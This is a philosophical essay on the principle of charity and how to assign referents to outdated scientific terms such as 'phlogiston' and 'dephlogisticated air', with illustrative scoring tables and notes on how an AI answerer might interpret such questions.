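Lewis's rationalization principle suggests another standard, that the best reading makes the speaker most rational. Robert Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, distinguishes two ways of understanding this. One is structural rationality, which concerns only the pattern of a person's attitudes. In a standard version, a structurally rational person has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, updates them on her experience, and does what she most wants to do among the things she thinks she can do.

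Structural rationality is too weak to identify anyone's beliefs. Williams draws on Lewis's argument that, for any sensible interpretation of a person, we can construct a deviant one that fits her experiences and actions equally well. The two interpretations agree about her attitudes to everything inside a bubble of space and time around her, but on the deviant one she has no opinions or preferences about anything outside it.

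Williams therefore adds substantive rationality, which he takes to mean responding properly to good reasons. Suppose someone has examined five hundred emeralds and found them all green. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed until later. All five hundred emeralds are grue as well as green. With suitable starting beliefs, a structurally rational person could conclude that every emerald is grue. If the evidence gives her a reason to believe that all emeralds are green and no reason to believe that all are grue, an interpreter should prefer the reading on which she believes that all are green.

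This standard can leave a speaker with many false beliefs. In one example, Williams assumes that acts are wrong when they violate Kant's categorical imperative, roughly the rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. Sally is a utilitarian who thinks that acts are wrong when they fail to maximize pleasure. When she judges an act "wrong", she blames the person who did it unless he has an excuse. On the Kantian assumption, blame is a reasonable response to wrongness but not to a mere shortfall of pleasure. Her word therefore refers to wrongness, even though her theory of wrongness is false and many of her verdicts may be too.

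One could make a similar argument about phlogiston from how Priestley reasons with the word. His inference from the smell of hot iron and the inflammable air is reasonable if "phlogiston" stands for a constituent that the iron gives off, but makes little sense if it stands for weight.

The weakness of this standard is that the interpreter needs a theory of what counts as a good reason. Williams acknowledges that the necessary premises are open to dispute. Some philosophers of probability think any coherent starting beliefs are as reasonable as any others, so they would deny that the person who expects grue emeralds is reasoning badly. Two answerers who agree about chemistry could therefore disagree about what a word refers to because they disagree about what counts as a good reason.

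Experimental evidence also suggests that people often reason badly. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had 142 undergraduates read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who was deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They then asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second description, which can't be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

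A charitable interpreter might suspect that the students took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she was a bank teller and *not* active in the feminist movement, which would make their answer sensible. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the option to say that she was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the movement. Fewer people made the error, but more than half still did, so the charitable reading explained only some of the answers.

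Stephen Stich used findings of this kind in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) against philosophers who held that human reasoning must be basically sound. Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett had argued in *Rationality and Charity* (1983) that a rule against ever interpreting people as irrational would settle an empirical question in advance. Such a rule would also hinder teaching people to reason better, since nobody can correct an error they aren't allowed to recognise. Thagard and Nisbett were willing to attribute irrationality when researchers had evidence for it and could explain what people were doing instead.

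Defenders of charity reply that an error is intelligible only against a background that is mostly sound. To find a fallacy in the Linda answers, Tversky and Kahneman had to assume that the students understood "and", knew what a bank teller was, and had read the description correctly. If the students had been wrong about all of this too, their answers would not have shown that they misjudged a probability. This reply succeeds against the view that people are thoroughly irrational, but it doesn't support maximizing rationality, since a background can be mostly sound without being as sound as possible.

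Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis never meant interpreters to make people as rational as possible. On Elliott's account, Lewis took the relevant standards from everyday psychology, in which people are expected to take shortcuts, so an interpretation can make someone too rational. The standard is near-enough rationality, which leaves room for error while making people more rational than not. An AI system that follows this standard need not invent a reading that makes a muddled question perfectly consistent.

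### Knowledge

Timothy Williamson proposed that charity should maximize knowledge. *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (McGlynn 2012) sets out Williamson's main example before criticising it. A man called Emanuel wrongly thinks he can read people's lives in their faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and forms many beliefs about "her" character and history. All of them are false of Celia but, by coincidence, true of Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of. He also believes "She is standing in front of me", which is true of Celia and false of Elsie. Counting true beliefs favours Elsie as the referent of "she", but Emanuel is obviously thinking about Celia.

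Williamson's explanation is that Emanuel's beliefs match Elsie only by luck, so they wouldn't be knowledge even if "she" referred to Elsie. If "she" refers to Celia, he knows at least that she is standing in front of him. The visual link between them matters because it lets him acquire knowledge of her.

McGlynn accepts that the link to Celia matters but denies that knowledge explains why. In his counterexample, Jane is in a trial of a hallucinogenic drug. She seems to see several people in her cubicle, but only one of them, Helen, is really there, and Helen looks no more real than the others. Jane keeps her attention on Helen and judges correctly that "she" is freckled and has green eyes. Jane knows that she is likely to hallucinate, and she could easily have been looking at one of the imaginary figures instead. So she plausibly doesn't know that Helen has freckles or green eyes, even though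 she is plainly thinking about Helen.

Williamson could reply, as McGlynn suggests by adapting Williamson's answer to another critic, that Jane's link to Helen *would* have given her knowledge in more normal conditions, and perhaps that is enough for reference. McGlynn admits that he can't find a counterexample to this weaker claim. But he thinks it ties reference to knowledge too loosely to support Williamson's larger view that beliefs by their nature tend to be knowledge.

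The part of the proposal that is useful to an answerer survives this criticism. Emanuel's beliefs fit Elsie by accident, and an accidental fit is poor evidence of what someone is talking about. A reading of "phlogiston" could also fit the chemist's beliefs by accident.

### What the speaker would give up last

An interpreter who chooses a reading by counting something also needs a rule for how to count it. Al-Khalfa shows how much that rule matters with a case adapted from Saul Kripke. A speaker meets a butcher who introduces himself as Jones. The next day, the speaker sees Smith raking leaves in the distance, mistakes him for the butcher, and accepts "Jones is raking leaves." "Jones" still refers to the butcher. But in Al-Khalfa's simplified model, only four of the eight sentences the speaker accepts express knowledge if "Jones" refers to the butcher, while six do if it refers to Smith.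 One reason is that reading "Jones" as Smith turns the mistaken belief "Jones is this guy" into the trivial truth that Smith is Smith.

Counting each piece of knowledge once, however many sentences express it, reverses the result to four against two. But if the speaker has also studied the man with the rake closely, and accepts a few more sentences about "that guy" at the market, the two readings tie at seven each. What "Jones" refers to shouldn't depend on how many sentences the speaker happens to accept, or on how long he watched the man with the rake. Al-Khalfa adds that counting true beliefs has the same problem.

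Jackman's weighted total depends on how entrenched the speaker's commitments are, not on how many there are. One commitment is more *entrenched* than another if the speaker, on learning that one of them was false, would keep it and give up the other. The right assignment of referents makes true the most entrenched set of commitments that can all be true together. It has to cover all the speaker's words at once, because a referent that makes the sentences containing one word true may make sentences containing other words false. In the case of Jones, a speaker who discovered his mistake would presumably say, "Oh, that isn't Jones," giving up the belief that the man with the rake was Jones and keeping the belief that Jones was the butcher he had met. The name therefore refers to the butcher.

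Jackman justifies this by looking at how people interpret themselves. When someone finds that two of her beliefs conflict, she keeps the one she holds more firmly and so treats it as true. Understanding another person means seeing the world from her point of view while remembering that it is a view of the real world. The interpreter should therefore choose the referents that the speaker would choose if she knew everything the interpreter knows. This restricts an answerer much more than Davidson's principle does, because the answerer supplies the facts but must use the asker's priorities to decide which of her beliefs to sacrifice.

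The weighted version can also accommodate two cases in which what a word refers to doesn't seem to match the speaker's beliefs. Kripke argued that "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel even if everything we believed about him were false of him and true of somebody else. Tyler Burge described a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so reading his word "arthritis" as also covering thigh pain would make more of his beliefs true. Most philosophers agree with Burge that the man means arthritis and is mistaken.

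Jackman answers that both cases leave out commitments that people rarely put into words. We assume that memories and reports are about whatever gave rise to them. If a hermit nobody had heard of happened to fit everything we believe about the philosopher Thales, we would not conclude that we had been talking about the hermit. The man with the sore thigh likewise assumes that he shares a language with his doctor. If he hears a doctor say that calcium supplements promote arthritis, he believes it. When a doctor corrects him, he accepts that he was wrong, because he is more committed to sharing the doctor's language than to his belief about his thigh.

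The unspoken commitments that Jackman attributes to speakers show up in behaviour, which gives a way to check that he isn't inventing them to fit each case. If people never deferred to correction, or deferred only to make conversation easier, there would be much less reason to give their words the meanings that experts use. People who ask about phlogiston also differ in whether they would defer. A pupil who met the word in a textbook would accept a historian's correction, so when he uses it, it means what it means in the history of chemistry. Priestley deferred to nobody on the subject, so we have to work out what he meant from his own commitments and those of his colleagues.

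The weighted version has trouble when a speaker has no settled priorities among his commitments. He might keep A over B, B over C, and C over A, or his priorities might change from day to day. Jackman accepts that what the speaker means is then partly indeterminate, and thinks this matches our ordinary judgements about meaning. An AI system can also learn little from one short message about what its author would give up, though it can sometimes ask him which of two commitments he would keep.

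### When the interpreter knows far more than the speaker

Maximizing truth is riskier for an AI system than for Davidson's interpreter because the system can draw on far more chemistry than anyone knew in 1775. In modern chemistry, a burning metal gives up electrons to oxygen. Metals and charcoal both contain electrons, electrons come in amounts, and chemists describe charcoal as supplying electrons when it turns a calx back into metal. If "phlogiston" refers to electrons, most of the commitments behind question 2 are true, and its answer is yes.

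Electrons are far from a perfect fit for "phlogiston". The chemist thought a calx was what remained after the phlogiston had gone, but a calx contains as many electrons as the original metal, plus those that came with the oxygen. Still, if "phlogiston" refers to nothing, nearly everything the chemist said about what it does is false. Taking the word to refer to electrons therefore probably makes more of the chemist's beliefs true.

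J. J. Thomson discovered the electron in 1897, ninety-three years after Priestley died. An answerer that used this reading to make the phlogiston theorist right would credit him with knowledge that nobody then had. The result would also depend on who was interpreting him, but what he believed in 1775 can't depend on how much chemistry his interpreter has learned. A chemist in 1850 had never heard of electrons, so he could not have thought of this reading and would have concluded that the theorist was wrong. The more an answerer knows, the more candidate referents it has, and the more likely it is to find one that would make an old error true.

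Williamson makes the same complaint with a more extreme example. He says that Davidson's principle favours an interpretation on which Stone Age people assent to truths of quantum mechanics, if it happens to fit the structure of their language. Davidson has a partial defence, because his interpreter must also match sentences to the circumstances in which speakers accept them. This should exclude many readings about quantum mechanics, but it doesn't exclude reading "phlogiston" as "electrons", since metals lose electrons whenever they burn, which is when the chemist says they lose phlogiston.

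Davidson himself welcomed the idea of an interpreter who knew everything. In 1983 he asked readers to imagine one who knew all the facts about the world and about what would cause a speaker to accept any sentence. His argument runs as follows:

1. The omniscient interpreter uses the same charitable method as any other interpreter.
2. She therefore finds the speaker mostly right by her own standards.
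3. Since she is omniscient, whatever is right by her standards is true.
4. So the speaker's beliefs are mostly true.

He aimed this argument at sceptics who think that all our beliefs about the world might be false. If it works, a knowledgeable answerer could also interpret the asker as mostly right without distorting what the asker believes.

Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton replied in *Davidson's Theism?* (1985) that the argument needs an omniscient interpreter who actually exists. If she is only imaginary, it shows at most that speakers would be mostly right in a situation that included her, and our situation may be different. A defender can answer that she needn't exist, because having a certain belief is just being someone to whom a fully informed interpreter would attribute it. McGlynn describes theories of this kind, on which the principles of interpretation give our thoughts their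 meaning. But this answer assumes that charity helps give beliefs their content, and a sceptic has no reason to grant that.

Even a successful argument would not support the electron reading. It would show only that the speaker is *mostly* right, and the chemist can be mostly right while being wrong about phlogiston. An interpreter also need not attribute her own knowledge to the speaker. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, yet Lewis tells her not to attribute beliefs to Karl that he had no reason to hold. The chemist's evidence gave him a reason to believe that something escaped from burning metal, but not to believe anything about particles inside atoms.

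This refutes the claim that the chemist knew about electrons, but he might have referred to them without knowing what they were, just as people talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was made of hydrogen and oxygen. Lewis separates the two issues in his postscripts with Kripke's example of Pierre, who has heard that a city called "Londres" is pretty. We can truly report that Pierre believes London to be pretty. But if the city he had heard of under that name had been Bristol, he would have believed Bristol to be pretty, even though nothing in his head would have been different. An answerer could similarly say that the chemist was talking about electrons, as long as it didn't attribute beliefs from modern chemistry to him.

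It would then need a reason to connect his word with electrons besides the number of beliefs that come out true. Under Williamson's approach, it would look for a way the chemist could have learned about electrons. He could not have learned about them from the smell of hot iron, because electrons have no smell. His experiments with charcoal and calxes are a better candidate, because the reactions in the furnace involved electron transfer, but those experiments connected him just as closely with oxygen.

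On Jackman's approach, the answerer would ask what the chemist would say if somebody taught him modern chemistry. He might say "So that is what phlogiston is", or he might say "So there was no phlogiston after all." The answerer's greater knowledge helps here, because the answerer can work out what the chemist would have to learn. Jackman also guards against correcting a speaker's claims in the course of interpreting them. Someone who points at a salamander and says "That's a lizard" would change his mind if he knew more, but an interpreter should still report him as having made a false claim about a salamander, not as having said that it was one. An answerer can therefore use what the chemist would have learned to identify what he was talking about, while still treating his mistakes about it as mistakes.

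We have some historical evidence of how he would respond. Richard Kirwan, who had published a defence of phlogiston in 1787, gave up the theory in 1791. He and others who changed sides generally stopped believing in phlogiston, rather than announcing that it had turned out to be something else. This suggests they were more attached to the belief that phlogiston was a particular substance than to the belief that burning metals lose it. The evidence is incomplete, since nobody could offer them electrons as an alternative.

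### Question 2 under each standard

Question 2 was "Does a metal lose phlogiston when it burns?" The answers below assume the asker is a chemist who follows Priestley. Only maximizing the number of true beliefs favours a plain "yes", and it does so because of what the answerer knows.

| What the reading maximizes | What "phlogiston" probably refers to | Answer to question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True beliefs, by the answerer's lights | Electrons, if the answerer counts beliefs about phlogiston; possibly nothing, if being right about most other things is enough | Yes on the count; no if the answerer treats the theory as an explainable error |
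| Beliefs the answerer would have had in his place | A substance that escapes in burning, which doesn't exist; but the standard explains his belief better than it fixes his meaning | No |
| Fit with Lewis's shared inductive method and values | The same supposed substance, since his evidence supported it and gave him no reason to believe in electrons | No |
| Good reasoning | Whatever makes sense of his inference from the smell and the inflammable air, which is again an escaping substance | No |
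| Knowledge | Unclear, since he doesn't clearly know that metals lose phlogiston on any reading | The standard doesn't settle it |
| Truth of his most entrenched commitments | Nothing, if he would insist that phlogiston is a substance that leaves the metal for the air; perhaps electrons, if he would insist only that it is what charcoal gives back to a calx | No in the first case, perhaps yes in the second |

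## Assigning a referent to a term the answerer lacks

Jackman's weighted total is specific enough for an answerer to try. For each candidate referent, the answerer adds up the weights of the commitments that referent would make true, giving the most entrenched commitments the most weight. This method works well for "dephlogisticated air" but badly for "phlogiston".

### A name for the gas in the jar

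Priestley described his new gas at length before he named it. His 1775 account, which Le Moyne College reprints, contains at least six commitments about it:

- Heating a calx of mercury gives off the gas.
- A candle burns in it with an unusually vigorous flame.
- It still supports a candle after several minutes' shaking in water.
- A mouse lives longer in it than in common air.
- It takes up more nitrous air than common air does.
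- It contains very little phlogiston.

Oxygen makes the first five commitments true. Nitrous oxide was a serious rival at the time, because a candle can also burn in it with an enlarged flame, and Priestley at first took his new gas for something similar. But nitrous oxide dissolves readily in water, and animals can't live on it. Common air passes the test with water, but it can't be better than common air. The sixth commitment doesn't distinguish these gases, since none of them contains any phlogiston. Oxygen therefore satisfies every commitment that either rival satisfies, and more, so it has the highest total whatever positive weights the answerer gives the first five.

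According to *Reference, natural kinds and elements*, chemists of the time used "dephlogisticated air" interchangeably with other names for oxygen, even when the names came from opposing theories. Opponents of phlogiston had no equivalent for the word "dephlogisticated" alone.

### Priestley's phlogiston

Before scoring "phlogiston", the answerer has to decide whose commitments to count, because pooling those of every phlogiston theorist would produce a theory that none of them held. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*, show that there was never a single phlogiston theory. Georg Stahl, who first used the word as a noun, made phlogiston one of four basic principles of matter. His follower Juncker held that it was also the matter of colour. Macquer's influential 1764 textbook dropped Stahl's four principles and treated phlogiston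 as a compound.

Priestley's own views are a better basis, although they changed too. In 1783 he used a burning lens to heat minium, a red calx of lead, in inflammable air, now called hydrogen. The minium turned into lead and some of the gas disappeared. As *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* recounts, he decided that the gas was "no other than that to which chemists had unanimously given the name of phlogiston". Lavoisier, the French chemist who led the opposition to phlogiston, replied that oxygen from the calx must have combined with the gas to form water. Priestley had done the experiment over water, so nobody would have noticed a little extra. When he repeated it over mercury, he found the water. He still believed in phlogiston, but adopted Henry Cavendish's suggestion that inflammable air was phlogiston combined with water.

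By 1796 Priestley was calling phlogiston the "basis of inflammable air". He also held that charcoal and other combustible substances contain phlogiston. Together with what he had said since 1775 about metals and the air, this makes six claims to score.

### The candidates

An answerer can always propose that "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Of the other candidates, only hydrogen had the support of phlogiston theorists. In 1766, Cavendish took inflammable air (hydrogen) to be pure phlogiston, though he later revised his theory. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, reports that several prominent theorists also identified the two, and that this view was fairly well entrenched by the early nineteenth century.

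Electrons are a later proposal for what "phlogiston" refers to. The chemist Gilbert N. Lewis compared the two in 1926, and the essay *Lost in innovation* takes up his comparison. It adds that free electrons explain the properties metals share, which phlogiston theorists had attributed to a common ingredient and Lavoisier's chemistry couldn't explain.

A third candidate is chemical energy. *Polemic History Phlogiston Theory Electron Transfer Voltage* replies to a 2006 article by Habashi that identified phlogiston with the electron. The reply proposes a different quantity:

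phlogiston = *n* × *F* × *E*

Here *n* is the number of electrons transferred, *F* is the Faraday constant (the charge on a mole of electrons, about 96,500 coulombs), and *E* is the voltage the reaction can produce. The product is the most electrical work the reaction can do. When zinc displaces copper from a solution, each zinc atom gives up two electrons at about 1.10 volts under standard conditions, or 212 kilojoules per mole. Iron also gives up two electrons per atom when it displaces copper, but at only about 0.78 volts, or 151 kilojoules per mole. If phlogiston is electrons, the two metals lose equal amounts of it, whereas according to the formula zinc loses about 40 per cent more.

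Some chemists used phlogiston much as we use energy. According to the SHiPS Resource Center, the geologist James Hutton accepted that plants take in carbon and hydrogen and release oxygen, but also thought that they made phlogiston using sunlight. He used this to explain why coal burns.

### Scoring the candidates

The weights below are inventions for illustration. A candidate earns the whole weight of a commitment that it makes true and otherwise earns nothing.

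| Priestley's commitment | Invented weight | Nothing | Hydrogen | Electrons | Chemical energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A burning metal gives off phlogiston | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A metal is a compound of its calx and phlogiston | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supplying a calx with phlogiston turns it back into metal | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Metals, charcoal and sulphur all contain the same phlogiston | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
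| Inflammable air is phlogiston, alone or combined with water | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Burning loads the air with phlogiston until a flame goes out | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **0** | **10** | **11** | **6** |

No candidate satisfies the second commitment, because turning a calx into a metal always removes oxygen from it, whatever else the calx receives. None satisfies the last commitment either, since a flame in a closed vessel goes out when the oxygen runs low.

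Some of the other marks are debatable. Chemical energy gets no points for the third commitment because supplying energy isn't generally enough to turn a calx back into metal. Priestley knew that heat alone would revive one calx of mercury but not fully revive another. A more lenient marker might award the 5 points because making a metal from its calx does store energy, and chemical energy would then tie with electrons.

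Electrons win by 11 points to 10, but if the weight on the commitment about inflammable air rises from 5 to 7, hydrogen wins by 12 to 11. Priestley might have held that commitment more firmly in 1783, when he thought he had phlogiston in a vessel in front of him, than in 1796, after he had found the water. He could therefore have referred to hydrogen in 1783 and electrons in 1796 without noticing the change. That is hard to believe, which counts against trusting a lead of a point or two.

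Adding a commitment can also change the result. Suppose that the asker shares Priestley's six beliefs and also Hutton's belief that plants make phlogiston with the help of sunlight and that burning coal releases it. On a generous reading, this added belief is true of chemical energy but not of hydrogen or electrons. If it has a weight of 6, chemical energy has the highest score, 12.

The historical evidence about the weights is mixed. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Hasok Chang argues that chemists adopted Lavoisier's theory more slowly and less unanimously than historians usually suppose. Drawing on Douglas Allchin's research, he describes chemists who accepted oxygen because it explained the changes in weight, but kept phlogiston to account for what we would call energy. They evidently cared less than Priestley did about whether phlogiston was an ingredient one could collect in a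 jar. Kirwan, by contrast, gave up phlogiston altogether. An answerer that used one set of weights for all these chemists would misinterpret at least one of them.

One way to make the ranking more stable is to exclude some candidates before counting. Hricko (2016), in *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'*, objects to referents that distort the past by introducing later ideas. He proposes that a theoretical term gets its referent from the operations scientists use to identify what they are talking about. On this view "phlogiston" sometimes referred to hydrogen, but never to free electrons. His proposal fits the experiment with minium, in which Priestley had a gas he could make, store and test. It also excludes the electron reading, which already looked objectionable because it depended on how much chemistry the interpreter knew. But it leaves hydrogen in first place with 10 points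 out of 24, and Hricko claims only that *some* uses of the word referred to hydrogen.

### Assessing each use separately

A score of this kind gives a word the same referent in every sentence where the speaker uses it. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher rejected that assumption. *The Flight to Reference* (Bishop and Stich, 1998) sets out his account, which he developed further in a 1993 book while defending the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true. Larry Laudan had attacked this view by listing many theories, including phlogiston theory, that succeeded for a time although their central terms referred to nothing. Kitcher wanted to explain how Priestley could have reported real discoveries in the vocabulary of phlogiston theory.

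In Kitcher's account, a single use of a word can connect with the world in one of three ways, which he calls modes of reference:

- **Descriptive:** the speaker mainly intends to pick out whatever fits a certain description.
- **Baptismal:** the speaker mainly intends to pick out a particular thing that is present, or the kind of thing it belongs to.
- **Conformist:** the speaker intends to use the word as other people do, or as he did himself in the past. The referent then depends on a chain of earlier uses that leads back to a descriptive or baptismal one.

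Priestley sometimes used "dephlogisticated air" to mean air from which phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly emit, had been removed. Phlogiston does not exist, so the phrase then referred to nothing. At other times he mainly meant the gas that he and his mice had been breathing, and the phrase referred to oxygen. When he used it this way to say that the gas supported burning better than common air, he was stating a new truth. Kitcher describes the writings of the phlogiston theorists as "true doctrines trying to escape from flawed language".

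Kitcher (1982) applied the same general approach to the word "gene". A word's *reference potential* is the set of ways its uses can connect with the world. Speakers can share a word even when some of its uses have different referents.

An interpreter has to work out what the speaker mainly intended to decide which mode a use belongs to. Kitcher relies here on Grandy's principle of humanity, so the interpreter should attribute intentions that make sense given Priestley's beliefs and aims. If Priestley is comparing how long mice survive in two vessels, it makes sense to suppose he is concerned with the gases in them. If he is explaining what the gas is made of, he may be relying on the description.

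This explains the mouse question rather well. The asker has no jar in front of him and probably means by "dephlogisticated air" whatever other chemists mean by it. His use is conformist, and the chain leads back to Priestley. Priestley first called the gas "the air from mercurius calcinatus", after the mercury calx he had made it from. He could therefore pick out the gas without mentioning phlogiston, and only later gave it a name that expressed his theory.

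### Sorting the uses that refer from those that don't

Critics of Kitcher object that the interpreter cannot legitimately tell the two kinds of use apart. Priestley thought that the gas in his jar was air with very little phlogiston. As far as he knew, the gas fit that description, so he had no reason to mean the gas itself rather than whatever fit the description.

Priestley claimed in 1796 that when iron burns in a closed vessel, phlogiston from the iron unites with the dephlogisticated air to form phlogisticated air. Oxygen does disappear from such a vessel, which suggests that he uses "dephlogisticated air" to refer to oxygen. But he thinks the gas can take up phlogiston because it has so little already, which suggests that he means whatever fits the description "air with its phlogiston removed". Nothing in the passage makes either intention dominant.

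If the interpreter sorted the uses by which ones make sense in modern chemistry, Priestley's success in referring would depend on what later people thought. Sorting them this way also violates the principle of humanity.

Physical contact with the gas, without anyone's beliefs about it, doesn't determine which kind Priestley named. His jar contained oxygen, but the sample was also a gas, a breathable gas and a product of heated calx. Philosophers call this the *qua* problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to pick out the sample *as* a member of one kind. If Priestley did so by thinking of it as air without phlogiston, the reference of his term again depends on a description that nothing fits.

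We could also ask what Priestley would have said if he had learned that there was no phlogiston. He might have said, "I still meant the gas that the mouse breathed." The critics doubt that this question has a definite answer. Even if it does, they see no reason why something Priestley never said should determine what he was referring to in 1775.

The critics are right about the first method. Hricko's emphasis on operations partly answers the *qua* problem. Besides pointing at his jar, Priestley tested samples with nitrous air, a test that distinguishes oxygen from most other gases and gives a different reading for common air. His laboratory practice therefore narrows down the kind without help from modern minds or from the description.

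*Gases, God and the balance of nature* (McEvoy, 2015) shows that Priestley separated facts, by which he meant the properties he could observe in a substance, from hypotheses about their hidden causes. He regarded phlogiston as a hypothesis, useful for finding new facts but without lasting value as an explanation. When he reports how long a mouse lived, he is reporting what he would have called a fact, so his own distinction gives an interpreter some reason to connect the phrase with the gas. His choice of a name that mixed the hypothesis with the fact weakens that reason. It also doesn't apply to the sentence about burning iron, where he is stating a hypothesis.

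Jackman could reply that what Priestley would have said matters because it shows which commitments he already held most firmly. But nobody can ask him now, and he defended phlogiston to the end of his life, so we can only guess how to sort many of his sentences.

Bishop and Stich raise a different difficulty. Suppose Kitcher is right that Priestley's phrase referred to oxygen on some occasion, and that oxygen supports burning better than common air. To conclude that Priestley's statement was true, Kitcher needs another premise, roughly that a statement of the form "*a* is F" is true if and only if "*a*" refers to something and "is F" is true of that thing. Nobody would deny this premise, but at most one relation between words and things can make it true in every case. Kitcher has defined one complicated relation, and other philosophers have defined different ones that would connect Priestley's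 phrase with something else or with nothing. Bishop and Stich complain that Kitcher doesn't argue that his relation is the one that makes the premise true.

An answerer that scores candidates can't avoid this problem. It uses the premise when it fills in the table, because it marks a commitment as true when the candidate fits the commitment's description. Filling in the table doesn't show that the word refers to the candidate with the highest total. The answerer assumes this, and someone who thinks reference depends on causes or operations won't share the assumption.

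### How near is near enough?

"Nothing" will always score zero in the table, because each of Priestley's commitments is a positive claim about phlogiston. Any candidate that makes even one of them true will score higher. Heat would, for example, since burning metal gives off heat. An answerer that simply picks the candidate with the highest total will therefore hardly ever conclude that a word has no referent. To reach that conclusion, it needs to set a minimum score for candidates.

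David Lewis gives a method for assigning referents to new terms in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He starts with a theory that introduces new words and replaces each one with a variable. Simplified, phlogiston theory becomes something like "there is an *x* such that metals contain *x*, burning drives *x* off, and charcoal restores *x* to a calx." If exactly one set of things fits the resulting formula, and so *realizes* the theory, the new words name its members. If none does, they name nothing.

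Few theories are right in every detail, so Lewis allows for near misses. A theory's terms might name whatever comes nearest to realizing it, "if it comes near enough". Phlogiston theory, he says, "comes nowhere near". He doesn't say how near is near enough, though he describes a near miss as something that fits a slightly weakened or corrected version of the theory.

The same condition is easy to add to the scoring. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of commitment *i*, and let *t*ᵢ(*c*) be 1 if candidate *c* makes that commitment true and 0 if it doesn't. The candidate's score is

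*S*(*c*) = *w*₁*t*₁(*c*) + *w*₂*t*₂(*c*) + … + *w*ₙ*t*ₙ(*c*)

If *W* is the sum of all the weights, the word refers to the best candidate only if

*S*(*c*) / *W* ≥ θ

where θ is the threshold. Electrons score 11/24, or about 0.46. With θ at 0.4, "phlogiston" refers to electrons. With θ at 0.5, it refers to nothing. Raising the weight on inflammable air to 7 puts hydrogen first without getting it past one half, since it then has 12 points out of 26.

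The exact threshold may not matter very often. Julius Caesar fits four of Charles's five statements, or 0.8 if they all count equally, and oxygen fits five of the six commitments about dephlogisticated air, or about 0.83. With any threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, both qualify as referents and "phlogiston" has none. This gives a defender of charity some support, because interpreters could disagree substantially about θ and still agree about all three cases.

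However, the gap depends on which commitments are counted. Suppose the answerer drops the last commitment in the table, on the grounds that it is really about air. The candidates stay in the same order, because none of them satisfied that commitment, but the total weight falls to 21, and electrons now have 11/21, or about 0.52. Commitments that don't affect which candidate comes first can thus decide whether the word refers. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) identifies the closely related puzzle that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions help to define its terms.

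The principle of charity ranks readings but sets no threshold below which even the best one is too poor to use. Hilary Putnam proposed a principle of the benefit of doubt, which would set the threshold low. Under it, an interpreter takes earlier scientists to be referring to things that current science recognises whenever this is reasonably possible. A reading's generosity to those scientists isn't evidence about what they meant, and *Theoretical terms and the Principle of the Benefit of Doubt* argues that the policy has no justification.

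Philosophers disagree about the word "belief" for a similar reason. Bishop and Stich describe a debate over whether beliefs exist if our everyday theory of the mind is badly mistaken. Some philosophers say a theoretical term refers only to something with most of the properties the theory describes, and conclude that there are no beliefs. William Lycan is happy to give up large parts of the everyday theory because he thinks the word's history links it to some real inner state. He concludes that beliefs exist and that we were wrong about many of their properties. The two sides could agree on every fact of psychology and still disagree about whether beliefs exist.

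It is better to base the threshold on the asker's commitments than on the answerer's generosity. Some of those commitments may be conditions that anything must meet to count as phlogiston. If Priestley would have refused the name to anything that wasn't an ingredient of metals, a candidate that isn't one is ruled out, however many of his other commitments it satisfies. That would rule out hydrogen and chemical energy, and electrons would remain a candidate only if he didn't also insist that removing the ingredient leaves the calx. But in 1775 nobody had made Priestley choose between these commitments, and he may have had no settled view.

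An interpreter can also recognise what phlogiston theorists got right without giving their word a referent. James Ladyman argues in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) that the theory correctly described some of the world's causal structure. He thinks that some of its central terms can be regarded as referring, but that reference isn't the key to explaining what survives when scientists change their theories. Even if "phlogiston" refers to nothing, phlogiston theorists were right that burning charcoal and calcining a metal are the same kind of process, and that a chemist can reverse calcination.

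### The three questions again

In the question "Can a mouse live longer in dephlogisticated air than in common air?", "dephlogisticated air" is easy to interpret as oxygen, which makes the answer yes. Oxygen scores higher than the other candidate referents under any positive weights and passes any reasonable threshold. It is also the referent on Kitcher's account for a question about mice and jars.

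For the questions about burning metal and charcoal, the choice of referent changes the answer:

| If "phlogiston" refers to | Does a metal lose phlogiston when it burns? | How much phlogiston does charcoal contain? |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | No, because metals ordinarily contain almost none | Typically a few per cent by weight |
| Electrons | Yes, to oxygen | Six for each carbon atom, four of which take part in burning |
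| Chemical energy | Yes | About 33 kilojoules per gram, if the charcoal is nearly pure carbon |
| Nothing | No | None |

With the original weights and a threshold of 0.4, the answer about the metal is yes. If two points move to inflammable air, the answer becomes no because the referent is now hydrogen. If the threshold rises to one half, the answer is still no, but now because the word refers to nothing. An answerer shouldn't give a chemist a confident "yes" that depends on a choice between 5 and 7. Under most of these changes, no candidate fits very well, which favours treating "phlogiston" as a word without a referent.

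The charcoal question gives another reason for doing so. Someone asking in 1775 would not have expected an answer in electrons or kilojoules. The hydrogen figure would mislead him badly, though it looks much more suitable because it is a proportion by weight, which a chemist could write down and use. He wants to know how much charcoal contains of whatever turns a calx back into metal, and in charcoal that is mainly carbon.

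## Deciding between readings that fit equally well

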